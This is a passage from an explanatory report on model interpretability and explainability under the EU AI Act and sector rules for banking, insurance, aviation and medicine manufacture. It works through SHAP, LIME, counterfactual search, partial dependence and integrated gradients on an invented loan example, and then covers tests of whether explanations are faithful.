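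The more disputed part of her argument is about accuracy. She calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data whose columns mean something. Her team once predicted electrical failures in New York City, and on a fixed dataset their algorithms differed by at most 1%. They gained much more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again. She also describes a three-rule model that predicts a new arrest within two years for:

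- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The model's error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. This is strong evidence against COMPAS but weaker evidence about machine learning, because, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand. The documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it.

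A lender might also reply that one percentage point of accuracy is a lot, since it amounts to 1,000 decisions over 100,000 applications. Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that many organisations lack the staff. Zachary Lipton questioned which models count as readable, arguing in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a very large linear model or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The component counts for EBMs support his argument to some extent.

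Rudin proposed that lawmakers ban opaque models in certain high-stakes uses wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin also suggested a milder alternative, which would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Recent benchmarks mostly support her view on tabular data. The usual opaque competitors are XGBoost and LightGBM, which combine many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*.

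*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* compared six methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. A lower mean rank is better.

| Method | Form | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Additive, large | 2.75 |
| LightGBM | Opaque | 2.80 |
| XGBoost | Opaque | 3.20 |
| RuleFit | Compact readable | 3.85 |
| IAIML-A | Compact readable | 3.85 |
| IAIML-R | Compact readable | 4.55 |

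The paper's measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the synthetic datasets, the EBM averaged 0.935 and the two opaque methods about 0.930 each. The difference between 2.75 and 2.80 in the table is too small to matter, but the EBM clearly did no worse than the opaque methods. The result is more convincing because the paper's purpose was to introduce the two IAIML models, whose AUC averaged 0.006 to 0.014 lower than that of the other three.

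So the loss of accuracy in this experiment came from making the models compact. A lender may lose no accuracy if it accepts a model with thousands of lookup values, but it should expect to lose some if it wants the model to fit on a page.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) offers a way to recover some of the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. Its method uses a large pre-trained network to find which inputs act in combination, then builds those combinations into a readable model. On a public collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, an EBM with four such combinations ranked ahead of XGBoost. Overall, the method narrowed the gap between readable and opaque models but did not close it. A lender could similarly use an opaque model to find that missed payments and a recent move matter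 in combination, then add that one term to the model it actually uses. Rudin accepts this use of opaque models as a step in exploring data.

Billa and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 216 real-world datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. They included no opaque models, so their results don't show how readable models compare with opaque ones, but they help with choosing among the readable ones. When the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best, and plain linear models did worst. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and those who won't, EBMs did slightly better than the rest, and the results of most other methods overlapped. The researchers couldn't reliably predict the best method from a dataset's characteristics. A lender therefore has to try several methods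 on its own loans, and may find that a plain logistic regression is good enough.

They also warn that researchers introducing a new method can unintentionally favour it in their papers. The same caution applies to the benchmark in InterpretML's own documentation, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites as evidence that EBMs are competitive with XGBoost.

### Images and text

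A scorecard can explain a decision only if its input columns mean something. Someone chose to record "missed payments", and the number means the same thing in every row. With a photograph, the model receives a grid of brightness values, and the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing because the same face can appear anywhere in the picture. A scorecard with a line for every pixel would be transparent but useless. Words have the same problem to a lesser degree, because "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

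Neural networks do well on very large datasets with poorly defined features because they build their own intermediate features from the raw input. These features make the networks accurate, but nobody chose them to be understandable. Decision trees split on a single input at a time, even when hundreds of them are combined. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, this keeps them from beating neural networks on such datasets.

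Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into these models without losing accuracy. One approach is to compare a new case with earlier ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that doctors and lawyers already check decisions against past cases. A network that does this may be able to show which past images it relied on, though it still has to learn what makes two images similar.

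A readable model can become opaque again if one of its inputs is a score that a language model derives from text. The *Argo Collection* (2025), published by the risk consultancy iason, summarises a study of loans between private individuals in which a language model turned each borrower's description of the request into a risk score. Adding that score to an XGBoost model improved its predictions. A lender could also add the score to a scorecard as a fourth line. The applicant would then see that her description had lowered her total by, say, eight points, but not why.

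### Banking

Some sectors have their own rules that affect the choice of model. Large banks may, with their supervisor's permission, use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. On 28 July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) published a revised guide to these models, with a new section on machine learning that the ECB says the industry had asked for. The guide sets out what supervisors expect. It does not cover every lending decision, but it matters to a lender that uses the same model to set its capital and to approve loans.

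The ECB allows opaque models but requires more justification for them than for simple ones. According to iason's summary of the guide, a bank has to show a clear economic rationale for its model's structure and inputs, and justify any added complexity by the improvement in performance. This comes close to Rudin's milder proposal, since a bank can hardly show that complexity improves performance without testing a simpler model. In the loan example, the bank would have to show that the extra deduction of 0.06 improves predictions, and explain why people who miss payments soon after moving should be a greater risk.

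If the bank still chooses a model that is hard to explain, it needs tools that measure how much each input contributes, both overall and in individual cases, and it must document the tools' limitations. Its validation team, which must be independent of the developers, reviews the tools at least once a year. Before overriding a rating, staff must understand what drives it and consult the tools. The ECB also expects a bank to treat a switch from traditional methods to machine learning as a material change, which requires new permission.

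The European Banking Authority's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) had treated overfitting, staff skills and explainability as aspects of complexity two years earlier. The ECB updated its guide again in June 2026, but according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, that revision kept the machine learning expectations and only removed material on another subject.

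### Insurance and aviation

Insurance supervisors give companies more freedom to use opaque models. The *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*, which the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority issued in August 2025, concerns systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as those that price car insurance. Pricing for life and health insurance is high-risk and falls under the Act's requirements. Under the opinion, insurers should be able to explain their systems' results meaningfully, in a form that suits the recipient. Where a full explanation is impossible, they can still use the model if they control the risk with other safeguards, such as human oversight.

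In aviation, the timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out explainability objectives in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The objectives separate the needs of engineers, certification staff and accident investigators from those of pilots and air traffic controllers. The first group can study a model for weeks, but a pilot may have only seconds, so the developer has to work out which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be and when to show it. A readable model is therefore not necessarily better in a cockpit, since reading it may take too long. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI based on this work.

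### Medicine manufacture

The strictest of these sector rules is the draft Annex 22 of the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice. It would govern AI in the making of medicines. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and an international inspection body wrote it jointly, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The text was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026 (Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*). The inspectors plan to send a final version to the Commission by the end of the year (*New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*).

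For critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used" in these applications. That could change, because some respondents supported allowing them and EMA was still considering the matter when it held an expert workshop in summer 2026.

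The draft doesn't exclude a model just because it is opaque. A neural network that uses photographs to reject damaged tablets can meet both conditions, even though nobody can follow how it reaches its results. But the draft does require a record of the features that contributed to a result. It names SHAP and LIME, another feature attribution method, and heat maps that mark the important parts of an image. Someone then has to review those features before the manufacturer approves the test results. GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft* gives the example of a tablet inspection model that reacts to the background lighting instead of the tablet's surface.

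The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a comparable failure in his article for Pharmaceutical Online. A client's tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing incidents from written reports. Its developers had trained it on reports from a sterile manufacturing site. When the client used it at a packaging site, it found no words such as "sterile" and rated every incident medium or low. Staff approved the ratings one by one because each looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the fault only when they compared several months of results. A list of the words behind each rating might have exposed it sooner, if the method producing the list had identified those words correctly.

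## Computing explanations for an opaque model

A lender that keeps its opaque model can explain individual scores with post-hoc methods. Most of these methods run the model on altered versions of an application and compare the scores. They differ in how they alter the application and what they report.

| Method | What it reports | Access needed | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each input's share in one score | Queries; faster versions need the model's structure | 2ᵖ for p inputs if exact, often thousands if estimated |
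| LIME | A simple model that imitates the opaque one near one application | Queries | Often thousands |
| Counterfactual search | Changes that would have reversed the decision | Queries for small tables, usually gradients otherwise | Up to thousands |
| Partial dependence | The average score at each value of an input | Queries and a set of real applications | One per application and value |
| Integrated gradients | Each pixel's or word's share in one output | Gradients, normally computed from the weights | 20 to 300 |

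### Eight versions of one application

The invented loan model has only three inputs, so the lender can try every combination of the two applicants' facts. Each row below takes the named facts from the refused applicant and the rest from the reference applicant. The pass mark is 0.50.

| Facts taken from the applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Approve |
| Income | 0.60 | Approve |
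| Missed payments | 0.55 | Approve |
| Time at address | 0.65 | Approve |
| Income and missed payments | 0.45 | Refuse |
| Income and time at address | 0.55 | Approve |
| Missed payments and time at address | 0.44 | Refuse |
| All three | 0.34 | Refuse |

Filling in this table takes eight queries and doesn't require access to the model's weights. The table contains everything the lender needs for a feature attribution and a simple counterfactual.

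### Shapley values

The applicant scored 0.36 less than the reference applicant, and a feature attribution has to divide that gap among three facts. Changing one fact at a time gives different results depending on which applicant the lender starts from. Giving the reference applicant two missed payments lowers the score by 0.15, while removing them from the real application raises it by 0.21. The results differ because the model deducts an extra 0.06 for the combination of missed payments and a recent move.

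Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. To apply it to a credit score, the lender starts from the reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one by one, and records how much the score changes at each step. The lender repeats this for every possible order of the facts, which means six orders for three facts, and averages the changes for each fact.

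| Order of swapping | Income | Missed payments | Time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payments, address | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Income, address, payments | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Payments, income, address | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Payments, address, income | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Address, income, payments | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Address, payments, income | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
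| **Average** | **−0.10** | **−0.18** | **−0.08** |

The averages add up to −0.36, the whole gap. Missed payments get their own 0.15 plus half of the extra 0.06, and time at address gets its own 0.05 plus the other half.

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S come from the applicant. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For missed payments:

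⅓(0.55 − 0.70) + ⅙(0.45 − 0.60) + ⅙(0.44 − 0.65) + ⅓(0.34 − 0.55) = −0.18

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley because it takes the missing facts from a single reference applicant, the baseline. A different baseline would produce different shares.

In this result, the applicant's missed payments account for half of the gap between her and the reference applicant, but that doesn't show her how to get the loan. She might reason that clearing the missed payments would add 0.18 and bring her to 0.52, but the model would actually give her 0.55. If the pass mark were 0.54, she would wrongly expect to be refused again. She also can't see the extra deduction, because the three numbers split it between two facts.

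The shares also do not predict what would happen if the applicant's life changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* against confusing attributions with causal effects. If she found a better-paid job in another city, her income would rise, but her time at her address would go back to zero.

### What counts as a missing fact

The best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered all explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, and proved that only one of them has these properties:

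- local accuracy: the numbers, plus a starting value, add up to the model's output;
- missingness: an input that is absent gets zero;
- consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

This theorem is a strong argument for SHAP, but it only settles how to divide the score once someone has defined v(S). A credit model can't usually run without an income, so whoever computes the explanation has to decide what the model receives when income is "missing". There are three common choices:

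- Under the baseline version, missing facts come from one reference person, as in the loan example.
- Under the interventional version, the lender repeats the calculation with many reference people and averages the results.
- Under the conditional version, it averages the model's scores for people who share the facts that are present. With only income present, that means people who earn 1,600 euros.

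The conditional and interventional versions agree if the inputs are statistically independent, which is rare in data about people. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as the conditional version, then assumed independence to make it easier to estimate. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the popular Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP algorithms typically compute the interventional version. A lender that reports "SHAP values" without saying which version it used has not fully defined them.

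Each choice has a drawback. The baseline and interventional versions combine details from different people, so they may run the model on applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years at one address. The training data contained no such people, so the model's scores for them may mean little.

The conditional version avoids impossible applicants but can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model gave no weight to seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional method assigned each of them a share of the credit. In lending, because sex and income are correlated, such an explanation could make a model appear to rely on an applicant's sex when it used only income. The conditional version also works badly when exact matches are rare. If an applicant has no exact value in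 common with any past applicant, a calculation on the raw data gives every input an equal share, whatever the model does. Analysts can count near matches instead, but then they have to decide how close a match must be.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state theirs.

### The cost of SHAP

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, 20 have over a million, and 30 have over a billion.

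Software can avoid this if it can use the model's structure, as it does for models built from many decision trees. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists other efficient exact methods, including some for linear models. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Marzouk and colleagues proved that exact baseline and interventional values are also practical to compute for tree ensembles that predict a quantity. They proved that computing these values is computationally hard for neural networks and for tree ensembles that only return a class, even with a single baseline.

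Anyone who can only send queries has to estimate. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, scores a sample of the combinations and fits a linear regression to the results. It gives each combination this weight:

(p − 1) / [ number of sets of size |S| × |S| × (p − |S|) ]

In the loan example, the six mixed applications each have a weight of ⅓. The formula gives infinite weight to the two unmixed ones, so the regression has to match 0.70 and 0.34 exactly. The fitted coefficients are −0.10, −0.18 and −0.08, the same as in the full calculation. With three inputs this saves no computation, but with 30 the software can use a few thousand combinations instead of a billion.

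Estimation can still be slow. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds on average, even though the comparison included only datasets with few inputs. A model trained to produce its own Shapley values took 0.06 seconds and agreed closely with Kernel SHAP. This approach is attractive for a lender choosing a new model, but it doesn't speed up explanations of a model the lender already has.

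A single estimate also doesn't show how far off it might be. One remedy is to repeat the estimate and look at the spread. In *Verified SHAP* (2026), 100 repetitions of Kernel SHAP took about two to six minutes on three tabular datasets. The paper's own method takes longer than a single estimate, but calculates upper and lower limits that provably contain the exact values for a neural network. The experiments capped each calculation at ten minutes.

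Choosing the combinations more cleverly can also reduce the computation. Standard estimators fix their sampling scheme in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the scores from earlier runs to choose the next combination. In the same total time, the method was more accurate on average than the best fixed schemes, provided that one run of the model took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. Many credit models respond much faster, so a lender may do just as well with the simpler schemes.

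### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It fits a small readable model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case. The software:

1. describes the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image;
2. removes parts at random to create altered versions, often thousands of them;
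3. runs the opaque model on each version;
4. gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original;
5. fits a simple model, usually a linear one with a limited number of inputs, to the weighted results.

The last step makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, g is the simple one, z is an altered version of the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

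For the loan, the eight rows of the table can serve as the altered versions. Suppose a row's weight halves with each fact that is swapped for the reference applicant's. The best linear fit then gives −0.10 for income, −0.19 for missed payments and −0.09 for time at address. It predicts 0.347 for the applicant's own case instead of 0.34, so the numbers no longer add up exactly.

A different σ would change the answer. If the weights fell very steeply, the figure for missed payments would approach −0.21, and if all eight versions counted equally, it would be −0.18. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic and can break local accuracy or consistency. Their Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with weights that avoid this. Someone might reasonably give more weight to cases similar to the applicant's, as LIME does, but LIME has no rule for choosing σ.

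LIME also assumes that a simple model can imitate the opaque one near the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the opaque model is highly non-linear there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. The software can at least measure how well the simple model fits the altered versions and report that with the explanation. The choice of parts also matters. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of image patches cannot explain why, because the colour covers the whole image.

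A LIME explanation gives an applicant a ranking of the facts about her, much like the one from SHAP. If the lender limits the list to two facts, it leaves out her time at address, even though that lowered her score. Neither method shows what would have changed the decision.

LIME only needs to query the model, and its running time depends mainly on how quickly the model produces predictions. In 2016, explaining one prediction with 5,000 altered versions of the input took under three seconds for a model of 1,000 trees on a laptop, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

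Lists of the words that most influenced a prediction can be useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

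### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to inform people about automated decisions without describing a model's internal logic. The lender can read several of them from the table of eight scores.

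| Change to her application | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 3,000 euros | 0.44 | Refuse |
| 60 months at her address | 0.45 | Refuse |
| No missed payments | 0.55 | Approve |
| Income of 3,000 euros and 60 months at her address | 0.55 | Approve |

The lender can therefore tell her that she would have been approved if she had missed no payments. Neither the higher income nor the longer stay would have been enough on its own.

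The table contains only two values for each fact, though. It doesn't show whether one missed payment instead of two would have been acceptable, or whether an income of 5,000 euros would have made up for both. To find the smallest sufficient change, the lender has to search the values in between and beyond. Wachter and colleagues do this by solving:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

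Here x is the real application, x′ the altered one, y′ the target score, and d the distance between the two applications. The software raises λ step by step until the altered application's score is close enough to y′. It also runs the search from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution.

The distance d has to combine changes measured in different units, such as euros and months. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which measures how far people in the data typically are from the median, and add up the results. Suppose this deviation is 700 euros for income and 27 months for time at address, and the lender uses one payment as the unit for missed payments. Clearing two missed payments is then a distance of 2. Raising income by 1,400 euros and adding 54 months at the address is a distance of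 2 + 2 = 4, so the search ranks the first option higher.

The lender had to choose the unit for missed payments by hand. If more than half of all applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The lender's choice of unit can then determine which explanation the applicant receives.

An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how much an explanation can depend on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race, then looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. For one black student with a grade average of 2.4, using a distance that ignored the inputs' different scales produced a grade average of 4.8 and a change of race. Using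 the scaled distance left the grades unchanged but raised the LSAT score from 28.5 to 35.8, again with a change of race.

The counterfactuals that changed black students' race showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students never changed race, although the same network scored them. A counterfactual that mentions a protected characteristic is therefore evidence that the model uses it, but a counterfactual can also omit a characteristic that the model uses.

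A single counterfactual may also be useless to the person who gets it. If the applicant really missed two payments, she can't undo them. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises:

average shortfall from the desired decision + λ₁ × average distance from the application − λ₂ × diversity

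The shortfall is zero once a suggestion passes the threshold by a set margin, so raising the score further brings no benefit. The diversity measure is zero if two suggestions are identical and rises as they differ more. Users can restrict the search, for instance by fixing some inputs or setting a maximum income.

For the loan, DiCE could return both the option with no missed payments and the option with a higher income and a longer stay at the same address. The second is possible, but it would take the applicant four and a half years, and the lender may well have replaced its model by then.

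Both methods search the possible applications by following gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. DiCE takes up to 5,000 steps. Computing gradients normally requires the model's weights, and models made of decision trees don't have usable gradients. When a model has few inputs, a lender can instead query it on a grid of altered applications.

Counterfactual search usually assumes that each input can change independently of the others. This can produce impossible advice. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advice to obtain a higher degree and become younger. They filter out suggestions that break known causal rules, but someone has to write the rules first. Wachter and colleagues defend the independence assumption for people checking their data, since a clerical error may well affect only one entry. If the missed payments were her bank's mistake,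 the applicant can see from the first counterfactual which entry to dispute.

Counterfactuals leave out how much each fact contributed. The applicant learns from this one that her missed payments were decisive, but not that her income had also lowered her score by 0.10.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence describes a model's overall behaviour. To see how the score depends on income, the lender takes a set of real applications, sets the income in all of them to 1,600 euros, and averages the scores. It repeats this for other incomes and plots the averages as a curve:

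PD(income) = (1/n) × Σ f(income, other facts of application i)

Here n is the number of applications, and the sum runs over all of them. The lender needs the applications and the ability to query the model. Someone outside the company might be able to query the model without having the applications.

Averages can hide differences between people. Suppose one in five applicants has been at their address for six months, like the refused applicant, and the rest for 60 months. Two missed payments would lower the average score by 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.162, but they would lower hers by 0.21. A related plot, individual conditional expectation (ICE), would show the two groups because it draws a separate curve for every application, but thousands of overlapping curves are hard to read.

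Partial dependence can also average in scores for impossible applicants, whose combinations of inputs are far from anything in the training data. Apley (2016) showed in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that this can make it unreliable when inputs are strongly correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the same warning about ICE.

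Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, makes only small changes to real cases. The lender divides incomes into narrow bands. For people who earn between 1,500 and 1,700 euros, it scores each application at both ends of that band and averages the differences. It then adds up these average differences from the lowest band to the highest:

ALE(income) = sum of the average differences up to that income − a constant that centres the curve

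An accumulated local effects curve takes two model runs per application, however many bands there are. Partial dependence takes one run per application for every point on the curve. Using census data on about 30,000 people, Apley plotted how a model's prediction of high earnings depended on age, education and working hours. Each accumulated local effects curve took about nine seconds, and each partial dependence curve about nine minutes. The two methods produced nearly identical curves, so the main benefit of accumulated local effects was speed. They are also more accurate when inputs are more closely related.

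These curves suit the technical documentation in Annex IV better than a letter to an applicant. They can help describe "the relevance of the different parameters", where "parameters" means inputs, but they don't explain any individual refusal.

### Gradient methods for images and text

SHAP requires a lot of computation when every pixel is an input. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels, so swapping them in one by one, in just one order, takes 10,000 runs of the model. Gradient methods require much less computation because a single backward pass through a neural network calculates the gradient for every pixel.

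But a plain gradient can miss an important input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Suppose a network has one input, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit even though it caused the entire rise.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

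IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

For a photograph, the baseline might be a black image, which the software brightens in small steps until it becomes the photograph. For text, the baseline might have zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline. 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to estimate them.

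The baseline affects the result of integrated gradients, as it does with SHAP. A pixel that is black in both the input image and the baseline gets zero credit because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a network rejected a tablet because of a black speck, a heat map made with a black baseline would give the speck no credit, and the developer would need another baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective.

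A heat map also shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights an elephant's body, a reader can't tell whether the network used the animal's shape or the texture of its skin.

### Matching methods to the AI Act

The AI Act names none of these methods. The appliedAI Institute's guide *Explainability* suggests that using readily available software for them could count as best practice. It lists free packages for SHAP, LIME and others, but doesn't rank the methods. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank ten methods by scoring them against Article 86 of the Act, Articles 13 and 14 together, and Article 11 with Annex IV.

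They first rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three categories: faithfulness, robustness (whether similar cases get similar explanations and how easily someone could manipulate them) and complexity (how short or detailed the explanation is). They then decided which properties each provision requires and gave each a legal weight λ: 1 if mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if only partly required. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated:

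category score = Σ (λ × rating) / Σ λ

compliance score = average of the category scores

For SHAP under Article 86, this gives 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. The best results were:

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence, 0.65 |
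| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence, 0.70 |

Anchors finds short if-then rules that almost always lead to the same decision. RuleSHAP, from an earlier paper by Sovrano, uses SHAP values to extract rules that imitate the model. Under Article 86, the formula also gives DiCE a score of 0.67, which ties it for third place, and LIME a score of 0.40.

Before scoring explanation methods, Sovrano and colleagues excluded those that produce the wrong kind of explanation for a provision. They excluded LIME, Anchors and DiCE for Annex IV because its documentation covers the whole system and is written before launch, while these methods explain one existing prediction at a time. They excluded partial dependence for Article 86 because it describes the model's overall behaviour, while the article concerns individual decisions. They kept SHAP for every provision because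 it explains single predictions, and a provider can also combine its values for many people to describe the model as a whole. The Annex IV exclusion is somewhat strict, since a provider could run LIME on hundreds of test applications before launch and summarise the results.

The ratings are the bigger weakness. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a first draft, then reviewed the scores against the literature and changed every one. The final scores are therefore expert judgements, not measurements, and they only compare these ten methods with each other. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but that check did not vary the ratings.

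SHAP's high score depends heavily on its top marks for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues reserve these marks for exact values and note that estimates, such as those from Kernel SHAP, can be less faithful. One of the marks is for including only inputs that influence the output, which the conditional version of SHAP failed to do in the diabetes experiment. A provider that cites this ranking in its documentation should therefore state which version of SHAP it used, what replaced the missing inputs, and whether the values are exact.

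## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

Sovrano and colleagues rated explanation methods in general, but a provider needs to know whether a method accurately explains the provider's own model. There is no known correct explanation to compare the method's output with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew which inputs mattered to a model, we would not need to estimate their importance.

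Researchers use indirect tests, which can expose a bad explanation but can't prove that one is good. The AI Act doesn't prescribe any of these tests or set a pass mark, but Sovrano and colleagues read Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86 as all requiring explanations that include every influential input and change little between similar cases.

### Removing the important inputs

If an explanation correctly ranks the inputs by importance, replacing the top-ranked ones with neutral values should change the output quickly. The usual baseline is replacing inputs in random order.

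In the loan example, the Shapley values rank missed payments first, income second and time at address third. If the lender replaces the applicant's facts with the reference applicant's one at a time in that order, the score rises from 0.34 to 0.70.

| Facts replaced | Score, Shapley order | Average score, all orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| One | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Two | 0.65 | 0.60 |
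| Three | 0.70 | 0.70 |

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies the same test to 30 series, and the Shapley order passes. Masking inputs in order of attributed importance changed the forecasts faster than masking them at random, by an average gap of 0.216 to 0.263 depending on the random seed. This is a weak test, though, because a ranking can beat a random order by getting the top input right and the rest wrong.

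A bigger problem is that removing inputs produces data unlike anything the model was trained on. Hooker and colleagues tested this on a standard image network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information.

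The ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", removes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important, trains a new model without them and measures how much accuracy falls. On three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings. Only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates did better. But the retrained model is not the one that made the decision, and it may rely on inputs that the original ignored. If two columns of a lender's data both record missed payments, removing the one that the original model used may not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the other.

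Later tests have tried to avoid retraining. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the ROAD test instead fills removed areas with estimated values, after its developers found that the shape of a removed area can itself reveal the right answer. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods also depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. They proved that this happens even with a linear model. Filling the gaps with zeros favours integrated gradients and three other methods, while adding random noise favours plain gradients.

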